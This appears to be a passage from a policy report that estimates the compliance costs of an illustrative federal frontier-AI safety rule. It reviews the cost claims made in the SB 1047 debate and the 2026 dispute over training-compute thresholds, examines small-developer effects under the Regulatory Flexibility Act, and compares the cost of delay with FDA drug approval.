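The example rule covers ten developers, each with two new models a year. Published figures cover only some of the duties, so the cost sheet includes several assumptions. Staff costs below assume $1 million a year per full-time employee, except those taken from the 2023 memo.

The low estimate for the reports is 333 hours per developer at the lawyers' rate, and the high estimate is 1,140 hours at $500 an hour, as before.

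The low estimate for testing includes about $1.4 million for the memo's internal testing team, which covers two models, plus computing worth 0.1 percent of a $500 million training run for each model. The high estimate assumes 20 specialists working all year and computing worth 1 percent of each training run.

The low estimate for protecting the weights is five additional security employees. The high estimate is 30, plus $10 million a year for equipment and $10 million for lost research time. The equipment figure is 1 percent of the price of a $4 billion computing cluster, spread over four years. The research-time figure is based on security checks taking up 2 percent of the working hours of 500 researchers.

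The low estimate for the audit uses the memo's price for outside testing of one model, about $440,000. The high estimate includes 1,000 auditor-days at $3,000 a day and two full-time employees to answer the auditors' questions.

| Duty under the example rule | Each developer, low | Each developer, high | All ten, low | All ten, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | $0.03 million | $0.57 million | $0.3 million | $5.7 million |
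| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $2.4 million | $30 million | $24 million | $300 million |
| Protection of model weights | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Outside audit | $0.44 million | $5 million | $4.4 million | $50 million |
| Total without the hold | $7.9 million | $86 million | $79 million | $856 million |

The high total is almost eleven times the low one. Security accounts for about 60 percent of both totals but has the weakest evidence of any duty. In the low case, it would remain the largest item unless a developer could meet the requirement with two or fewer additional employees.

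One way to judge the size of these sums is to compare them with the cost of training a model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and expect single training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. They rely partly on a consultancy's estimates, and the range is wide, so this comparison uses a round figure of $500 million per run. At that price, the combined compliance costs of all ten developers would equal about a sixth of one training run at the low estimate and 1.7 runs at the high estimate. A developer that trains two such models a year would spend the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.6 percent of its training costs on compliance.

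### Why the baseline matters most

The cost sheet prices the duties as if developers did none of this work today. It should count only the cost the duties add to current practice, and frontier developers already test their models and protect their weights. SB 53 also requires the larger developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Suppose current practice and state law already account for 80 percent of the testing and security the example rule would require, and the quarterly summaries for California save half the work of the federal reports. The rule's incremental cost then falls from $79 million to $19 million in the low case and from $856 million to $213 million in the high case. Audits rise from 6 percent of the total cost to 23 percent because neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires anyone to buy one, so none of their cost is deducted.

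The White House accord also reduces the cost of audits. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. If all six are among the ten covered developers, and their audits satisfy the example rule, only four audits a year are new. Both conditions are uncertain, because Nvidia is mainly a chip company and the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027.

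| Baseline | Incremental cost per year, low | Incremental cost per year, high |
|---|---|---|
| No testing, security or audits of this kind | $79 million | $856 million |
| Current practice and state laws | $19 million | $213 million |
| Current practice, state laws and the accord | $17 million | $183 million |

The 80 percent figure is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If current work covers only half of the required testing and security, the incremental cost under the last baseline is $39 million to $423 million, more than twice as much as at 80 percent. An agency could improve the estimate by asking developers what they spend, but developers would have some reason to understate their current efforts when arguing that a rule costs too much, and to overstate them when arguing that a rule is unnecessary.

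The baseline could also weaken over time. The accord is voluntary, and although SB 53 is binding, each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that halved its testing team could therefore still comply with the law.

Congress might also replace the state laws with a federal one. Developers would then save the cost of separate filings in California, New York and Illinois, and the analysis should subtract that saving. The saving would probably be small compared with the cost of testing and security, since developers would still do most of the underlying work.

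### Could AI do the compliance work?

AI may make some of these duties much cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes a near future in which AI agents evaluate other models, search them for flaws, draft transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Some developers already use AI to attack their own models in safety tests. The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature would pass a rule now but the rule would take effect only once AI tools could bring the cost of compliance below a set level.

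This would reduce the risk of regulating too early, but it would also make safety depend on a cost forecast. Someone would have to certify that the tools were good enough, and companies that wanted more time could argue that the tools were not. By the time an AI system can run a full set of safety tests on its own, it may also be capable of some of the things the tests are meant to catch.

Marino and Lane go further and argue that people will be unable to check AI systems by hand because the systems are too complex and change too quickly. They propose pairing one program that looks for violations with another that repairs them. Their design depends on the first program rarely passing a system that breaks the rules, and they acknowledge that verifying information from outside suppliers is still an unsolved problem. A safety agency would also worry if a developer used its own model to test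 that model's successor, since both might share the same flaw.

Automation would reduce these costs less than one might expect. The high estimate under the last baseline is $183 million. If AI cut the staff costs of testing and reporting by 80 percent, that total would fall to $149 million, and if it also did half the work of the additional security staff, to $119 million. The remaining costs are for equipment, computing, researchers' time, auditors and the people a developer still needs. Automated testing might even increase the computing bill, because a developer that can run a thousand times as many tests will probably run more.

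Some duties cannot be automated. An AI agent cannot physically guard a data center, and some tests need people to try to misuse the model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also points out that no tool can shorten a fixed waiting period. The example rule's 60-day hold would last just as long even with perfect compliance software, and it could become more expensive as AI improves because the delayed model would be worth more to users.

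## The disputed cost claims about California's SB 1047

If an agency published a cost sheet for a frontier AI rule, companies, investors and advocates would respond with their own claims. Many such claims were made in 2024 about California's SB 1047, an earlier bill by state Sen. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would be the first US law to require companies building large AI models to test them for safety. Opponents warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state, and supporters replied that it would cost the companies little. Hardly anyone on either side estimated the cost of compliance.

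### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which lawmakers passed in late August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have to hire an outside auditor each year. These duties resemble the tests, security and audits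 in the example rule, but SB 1047 did not impose a fixed hold on release.

The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August, so the date of each cost claim matters. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) summarizes, did not have the $100 million threshold that lawmakers had added by June. It required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities and, if they could, to certify that under penalty of perjury.

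The largest changes came in August. Lawmakers removed the criminal penalties for perjury, dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and set the cost threshold for fine-tuning, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts know well. One August change made the bill more expensive. Lawmakers moved the first yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

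### Claims with a number

The closest thing to an economic study of the bill was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the consultancy Encina Advisors completed on August 12, a week before the main amendments. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce publicized the report in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

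Encina measured the size of an industry in 2023, counting 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages and estimating that the workers paid $1.86 billion in state income tax. But it took the job and wage figures from a federal category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. That category includes many laboratories with no connection to AI and probably misses AI teams at companies classified under software.

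Encina did not measure the bill's effect on this industry. It did not estimate compliance costs or how many companies would leave, and it called the loss "difficult" to quantify. If losses were proportional to the share of the industry that left because of the bill, California would lose about 1,100 jobs and $19 million a year in income tax for each percentage point. The study gives no evidence on whether that share would be closer to 1% or 20%.

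The evidence that companies would leave was also thin. Encina relied partly on a question-and-answer page from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. Encina also noted that California's capital gains tax revenue had grown from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years. It called this a 32 percent increase, an error CalChamber repeated. The increase was 132 percent, and AI companies produced only part of it.

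Even an accurate estimate of departures would need adjusting for a federal analysis. Encina suggested that companies might prefer other US states because moving overseas costs more. If a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, the jobs move from California to Texas. The national cost is the expense of moving, plus any productivity the company loses by leaving a cluster of similar firms.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited a much larger figure when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom on August 22 to veto the bill: McKinsey's estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. That estimate covers all of generative AI, not just the part the bill might have affected. If the bill had cost a thousandth of that value, the loss would have been $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion a year, but the Chamber gave no reason to choose that fraction or any other.

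Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed to the fines in a letter to Wiener on August 2. On a $500 million training run, a first fine could be at most $50 million, and a developer would pay it only after a serious violation. If the chance of such a violation were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected fine would be at most $50,000 a year. Fines are also transfers, so a regulatory analysis would leave them out of total costs.

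The firm also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. It started from three existing models that had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three were original models, which had to exceed 10²⁶ operations to be covered.

### Claims with only a direction

The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote in March that a single provision could bring the development of covered models "to a halt". The provision made developers responsible for dangerous capabilities that outside experts might later bring out by fine-tuning. The group was criticizing an early draft, and the final bill no longer asked developers to certify that their models lacked such capabilities. A later Chamber of Progress page is titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.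 Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* adds that Texas would welcome companies that leave California.

As evidence that companies would leave California, Andreessen Horowitz cited announcements by Apple, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla that they would move their headquarters or build major sites elsewhere. Those decisions date from 2020 and 2021, and a headline that the firm cites gives lower costs and recruitment as Hewlett Packard Enterprise's reasons for moving. The firm's more relevant example is that Apple and Meta said in 2024 that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. But withholding a product is different from moving a company, and the loss falls on the users who go without it. Moreover, the rules at issue in Apple's case were about competition, not AI safety.

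The letter was more specific about startups, arguing that they would have to pay outside counsel to prepare their certifications, while large companies already employ many lawyers. That cost is real and easy to estimate from hours and fees. Andreessen Horowitz gave neither, although it could have asked the nearly 100 AI companies it had invested in.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune on August 6, according to CalChamber, that the bill's penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country. Warnings about open models had a plausible basis, because anyone can download and modify the weights, and developers cannot control what other people do with the models. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but it still required the developer to take reasonable care that modified versions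 would not cause critical harm.

The bill's supporters in the legislature also saw this problem. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model below the fine-tuning threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), doubted that any developer could guarantee those versions' safety. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training took 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore decide not to release its weights. How often this would happen, and what users would lose, remained unknown.

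Other opponents also predicted harm without measuring it. CalChamber (2024) reported that researchers from several California universities had signed a statement that the bill would "hamper economic dynamism", and that Rep. Zoe Lofgren had warned of damage to US competitiveness. Five months after the veto, CalChamber (2025) still cited "high compliance costs" without giving a figure.

### The supporters' case

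Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz in a July 1 letter, which the firm quotes in its reply. He argued that the $100 million threshold protected startups and that developers could already face lawsuits under existing law. He also argued that leaving California would not exempt companies, because the bill would apply to developers outside the state too. If he was right, a company that moved to Texas would pay for the move and still have to comply.

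Andreessen Horowitz replied that the Constitution limits a state's power over conduct outside its borders, and that many startups had raised well over $100 million. The constitutional question never reached a court. The funding argument is weaker because the threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, not a company's total funding. But the firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

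The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create "exorbitant costs for startups". It pointed out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, that the risk assessments largely matched official guidelines and what developers already claimed to do, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Work that developers already do belongs in the baseline, but the committee gave no estimate in hours or dollars, and a company's claim that it tests its models does not show how much testing it does.

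Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill. After lawmakers adopted some of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. The letter carries some weight because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill. But if compliance costs favor large developers, as Andreessen Horowitz argued, the bill might also have given Anthropic an advantage over smaller rivals.

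The Future Society, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, estimated in a 2023 memo on European rules that testing, documentation and quality management would cost about $1.5 million per model. Applied to SB 1047, that is roughly 1.5 percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model, the smallest the bill would have covered. Adding the high estimate of $5 million for a yearly audit raises the share to 6.5 percent. Neither figure includes security or the risk of lawsuits, the opponents' main concern.

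### What the state expected to spend

The most detailed estimates in the debate concerned the state budget. In May 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee reported that the Department of Technology expected one-time costs of more than $7 million and annual costs of more than $9 million, according to the record in CalMatters. The money would pay for 24 permanent positions and outside consultants, who would run the new regulator and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. For perjury cases, the committee estimated that four two-day trials would cost the courts $66,400 and that jailing one person for three years would cost a county $87,000.

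Lawmakers later removed both the regulator and the criminal penalties, so much of this estimate no longer applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported smaller costs for SB 53 in August 2025. The state Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight positions and consultants, and planning CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million.

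In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission for frontier AI. It expected state costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. It said it was "uncertain" whether AI companies would change their investment or hiring in California. On much the same question, Encina had written that companies "will" leave.

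### What happened after the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its design. He wrote that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025. The veto therefore did little to settle the dispute over costs.

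A year later he signed SB 53. Anthropic supported it, the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CalChamber opposed it unless lawmakers made changes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

No exodus of frontier developers followed, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco in 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, more than the $27.4 billion that Encina reported for all Bay Area AI startups in 2023. This is evidence against the broad prediction that any frontier AI law would drive the industry out of California.

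Investment growth under SB 53 is only weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have cost, because SB 53 is a much lighter law. Unlike SB 1047, it does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability or an audit. Its maximum fine is $1 million, whereas a fine under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million for a $500 million training run. Investment might also have grown faster without SB 53, which would be hard to detect during a boom. Supporters' prediction that SB 1047 would cost little is equally untested, since no developer ever had to comply with it.

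### What an agency could use

A federal agency has to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, but it can give them very different weights in its analysis.

| Type of claim | Use in a regulatory impact analysis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Government staffing estimates | Starting point for the government's own costs, updated for the final text | High |
| Specific problems with the wording | Changes to the rule or to the count of covered developers | High |
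| Developers already do the work | Baseline, once the agency has checked their spending | Medium |
| Fewer open models | Description in words and a request for data | Medium |
| Companies will leave | Alternative scenario, counting mainly moves abroad | Low |
| Size of the industry or of AI's benefits | Background only, without an estimate of the rule's effect | Very low |

Specific comments on wording can be useful even without a dollar figure. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz objected to the perjury provision, the missing cost threshold for fine-tuning, and a shutdown duty that seemed to cover models outside a developer's control. Lawmakers changed all three within the month. An agency can check such comments against the text of its own rule, so the commenter's financial stake matters less.

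If a commenter predicts that companies will leave, the agency could ask how many employees would move, where they would go, and which duty would cause the move. It could then run a break-even analysis to find how many departures would change its conclusion. A commenter who can't answer has still identified a risk, but the agency would have no basis for adding a dollar amount to the total.

The cost sheet for the example rule so far leaves out the government's own spending, but the staffing estimates can fill that gap. California expected to spend $2 million a year to enforce SB 53 and $9 million a year on the larger operation in the early version of SB 1047, which included work on CalCompute. The cost of a federal office that read 40 reports and checked ten audits a year might fall within that range. It would cost more if the office tested models itself.

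## Small developers and the 2026 dispute over a training-compute threshold

The claim that a safety law would hit startups hardest was made again in October 2026, this time about a federal bill. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models.

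Much of the early criticism came from people who wanted a tougher bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, worried that it was too strict.

### What each side says

Sacks wrote on October 17 that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but warned that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In the same post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ training operations is still the frontier. On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the cutoff was about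 one-hundredth of the level of leading models and that rich labs could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a financial test in addition to a compute threshold. The rule would cover a developer only if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of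 those ideas into legislative language.

If the draft keeps both the compute test and the revenue test, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget stays outside it however much computing it uses. If the draft has only the compute test, Sacks is right that it would cover developers well below the frontier. Sacks also says "eventually", and more companies will pass $500 million because AI revenues are growing quickly, but those companies will no longer be small.

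In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, 陈 (2026) counts five companies that pass both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is probably too few, since Microsoft and Amazon also train models and spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI. 陈 still argues that the draft would make entry expensive for newcomers. But since a company must pass both tests to be covered, a newcomer would bear the costs only after it had grown large.

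### How many developers each threshold would reach

Exact counts are hard to get because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it from public information, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. In April 2025 the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The table gives their 90 percent ranges beside a rough cost for one training run. The cost is based on a chip that can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour.

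| Threshold (operations) | Computing cost of one run | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | No forecast |

Many of the costs fall once per company, so the number of developers matters more than the number of models. Assuming five models per developer, the forecast implies about 21 to 61 developers above 10²⁵ and 9 to 30 above 10²⁶. At 10²⁷, the price of a training run probably limits the field to a handful of companies today. These figures are worldwide, so "most of Silicon Valley" looks like an exaggeration for this decade, even with no revenue test. Still, a threshold of 10²⁵ might cover about twice as many developers as one of 10²⁶, and the extra developers would tend to be smaller.

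A fixed threshold also covers developers with smaller budgets each year as chips improve. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the $14 million run will cost less than $5 million after three years.

### What the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 already requires federal agencies to examine how their rules affect small entities. It applies to most rules that an agency must open to public comment.

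The agency first identifies which affected organizations are small. For businesses, it uses the Small Business Administration's size standards, which set a limit for each industry on either revenue, normally averaged over five years, or number of employees. A nonprofit is small if it is independently owned and operated and does not dominate its field. A local government is small if it serves fewer than 50,000 people.

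The agency then decides whether the rule will have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". If not, the agency head can certify this under section 605(b), state the factual basis, and skip the remaining steps. The Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial", so agencies use rules of thumb. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance, for example, starts with cost thresholds of 1 and 3 percent of revenue.

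Without a certification, the agency publishes an initial analysis alongside the proposed rule. In it, the agency explains why it is acting, estimates how many small entities the rule will cover, describes the paperwork and professional skills they will need, and identifies overlapping federal rules. Most important, the agency discusses alternatives that would achieve the same goal at less cost to small entities, such as later deadlines, simpler reports or an exemption.

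The agency issues a final analysis with the final rule. In it, the agency responds to the public comments and any from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government. It also describes what it did to reduce the burden and explains why it rejected the other alternatives. The Act does not require the agency to choose the cheapest alternative.

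A small entity harmed by the final rule generally has a year to sue. It can challenge a certification or a final analysis, but not the initial analysis by itself. Courts mostly ask whether the agency made a reasonable, good-faith effort, and they can send the rule back or delay its enforcement against small entities. In *Southern Offshore Fishing Association v. Daley* (1998), a federal court in Florida rejected the government's certification that new shark-fishing quotas would not significantly affect small fishing businesses. The court ordered a new economic analysis but left the quotas in force. A startup that won a similar case against an AI rule might get a better analysis but still have to comply.

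### Would the 2024 certification hold at a lower threshold?

The Commerce Department used section 605(b) for its 2024 reporting proposal. In its Federal Register notice, the department chose industry code 518, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, as the closest match for AI developers. It described a small business as one with at most $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees, and noted that some industries have lower limits. Those two figures were the highest for any industry. The limit for code 518 was $40 million in revenue, with no limit on employees.

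The department justified certifying on the grounds that the few companies above the thresholds were all "well-resourced" and that small entities typically cannot get that much computing power. It expected the number of such companies to grow but noted that it would update the thresholds, which might limit how many more had to report.

The conclusion was probably correct in 2024, when, according to the department, 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the reasoning assumes that a "well-resourced" company cannot be "small", while the Act's size standards measure revenue or employees and do not count money raised from investors. Thinking Machines, an AI startup, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. A company in that position can afford a 10²⁶ run and still have almost no revenue.

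The choice of industry code also affects which labs count as small. An AI lab could plausibly belong under research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, the category Encina Advisors used to measure California's AI industry. Most firms in that category count as small if they have no more than 1,000 employees, whatever their revenue, so some quite valuable labs would qualify.

At a threshold of 10²⁵, the claim about computing power fails, because a company with $40 million in revenue and some venture capital can pay for a $14 million training run. The certification might still be justified because, even at $500 an hour, the reports would cost each company about 0.4 percent of $40 million. An agency could reasonably call that cost insignificant for a firm with steady revenue, but not for a firm with no revenue. It could not call the cost insignificant if the rule also required testing,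 security and audits.

### A fixed cost at $50 million and at $50 billion

The illustrative cost sheet for the example rule put compliance without the hold at $7.9 million to $86 million a year per developer. A very large developer would be closer to the top of that range, and a small one would be near the bottom. The small developer's two training runs might cost $14 million each instead of $500 million, which would remove nearly all of the $1 million for test computing and leave about $6.9 million for staff and auditors.

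| Duties | Cost and share of $50 million in revenue | Cost and share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, high estimate | $0.57 million, 1.1 percent | $0.57 million, 0.001 percent |
| All duties except the hold | $6.9 million, 14 percent | $86 million, 0.17 percent |

The full set of duties costs the large company about 12 times as much as the small one, but it takes up about 80 times as large a share of the small company's revenue.

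The baseline widens the gap between large and small developers. If current practice and state law already account for 80 percent of the large developer's testing and security, the rule adds only about $21 million to its costs, or 0.04 percent of revenue. A small firm that does little of this work today would pay almost all of the $6.9 million.

A developer with $50 million in revenue is slightly above every revenue limit for a small entity. Unless the agency classified the developer by number of employees, the agency could truthfully certify that the rule spares small entities even though this developer would spend 14 percent of its revenue on compliance.

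A lower threshold would also raise the national total. If moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ covered 30 more developers of this size, together they would spend $207 million a year, more than twice the $79 million low estimate for the original ten.

### What the Act misses

In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency must analyze a rule's effects only on the small entities that the rule directly regulates. A 20-person company that sells software built on a covered model falls outside that analysis, even if the hold delays its product by 60 days. Its losses would appear in the regulatory impact analysis as part of the delayed surplus, but the agency would not have to report them as a small-business effect.

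CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, while SB 1047 would also have imposed them on computing providers and auditors. If a federal rule had the same scope as SB 1047, its regulatory analysis would have to include small cloud companies.

Firms that modify someone else's model are harder to classify. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks cited Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, both of which further trained the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. For example, an open model might take 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a startup might add 3 × 10²⁴ of its own. If the rule counts both, the startup crosses 10²⁵ after spending about $4 million on computing. If it counts only the startup's share, someone could turn a model just below the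 threshold into a more dangerous one without being covered. SB 1047 included a separate threshold for fine-tuning to address this problem.

Universities and nonprofit labs could fall under a rule too. The 2024 proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centers, although its certification discussed only technology companies. Many nonprofit labs would qualify as small, because the Act sets no revenue limit for them. Comparing costs with revenue is a poor way to measure the burden on a lab that gives its model weights away, because it has no customers to pass the cost on to.

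The Act also provides no way to count companies that never start. Such companies have no revenue and cannot sue. The best evidence on how many there might be comes from European privacy law.

### Ways to spare small developers

A floor on revenue or spending, such as SB 53's $500 million revenue test, is the most direct remedy. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal suggested a floor of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The spending test is meant to cover labs with investors but no sales, which a revenue test alone would miss. But a lab with no revenue could spend $900 million a year on research, enough to build a very capable model, and still be exempt under Anthropic's 2026 version.

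The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes making a company's yearly spending on research or computing the main trigger, with less weight on any single model. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rule by keeping each model just under a compute threshold. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, sets one of its thresholds at 25 million monthly users in the United States. User numbers are a good guide to everyday harms but a poor guide to weapons risks, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

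Capability tests measure a model's danger more directly than training compute does. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of the bill took a similar approach by also covering smaller models if developers could expect them to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. It exempted developers who determined that their model could not cause massive harm, but a small company would have to test its model to learn whether it was exempt. The Future Society's 2023 memo put internal testing at €644,042 per model, so qualifying for the exemption could cost a startup a good part of what the exemption was meant to save.

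An agency could also adjust the compute threshold as the frontier advances. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to update both the cutoff and the metric. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep costs down and address Sacks's complaint about 10²⁵. But once another company trained a larger model, the rule could stop covering one that can help design a pathogen, even though that model would be no safer than before.

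Sacks would prefer to avoid an approval regime. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin 2026) reports that he wants to use product liability to discipline AI companies. Liability would spare small firms the fixed cost of audits and reports, but it is least effective for them when the damage is catastrophic. A company worth $50 million cannot pay for $1 billion in damage, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the $950 million it could not cover.

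The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would impose more duties on larger developers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo 2026) describes a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A small developer would therefore get less scrutiny than a large one with the same dangerous model.

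Phasing seems the best of these options for the example rule because the agency could use the rule's cheapest duty, quarterly reporting, to identify the small developers that need closer oversight. Reports from every developer above 10²⁵ would cost a company with $50 million in revenue at most about 1 percent of that revenue, and less if the form were short. The agency could then require tests and security from the few small developers whose reports raised concerns.

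## What drug approval shows about the cost of delay

Reports, tests and audits cost developers money. The example rule's 60-day hold would also make their customers wait. Economists have studied the losses from this kind of delay most closely in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has controlled the entry of new drugs to the US market since 1938. Their estimates vary widely, partly because some studies measure the effects of drugs arriving late and others measure the effects of drugs never arriving.

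### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that reviews products before release can approve a bad product, or it can reject or delay a good one. Statisticians call a wrong approval a Type I error and a wrong rejection a Type II error. In simplified form, the regulator wants to minimize this sum:

Expected cost = (share of bad products × chance of approving one × harm it does) + (share of good products × chance of rejecting one × benefit lost)

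For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of approving an ineffective drug raises the chance of rejecting an effective one. Drug companies usually design trials so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing and an effective drug has an 80 percent chance. If 100 drugs go through such trials and half of them work, about one ineffective drug passes and ten effective ones fail. If the regulator let 25 percent of ineffective drugs pass, the same trials would approve 12 or 13 ineffective drugs but fail only one effective one. The looser standard is better if rejecting an effective drug does at least 1.2 times as much harm as approving an ineffective one.

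Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the harm done by 25 of the most lethal diseases to calculate what chance of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept for each. The best level was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual 2.5 percent. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the level for cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6 percent. These results depend on how much harm is assigned to approving an ineffective drug and to rejecting an effective one, but they make it hard to call the FDA too cautious or too lax in general.

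Wrong rejections are harder to see than wrong approvals. A patient injured by an approved drug can sue the company or testify before Congress. A patient who dies while a useful drug is still in trials usually never learns of the drug, and the death is counted as a death from the disease. Officials are therefore blamed mostly for wrong approvals. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were an exception, because they were organized and knew which drugs they were waiting for.

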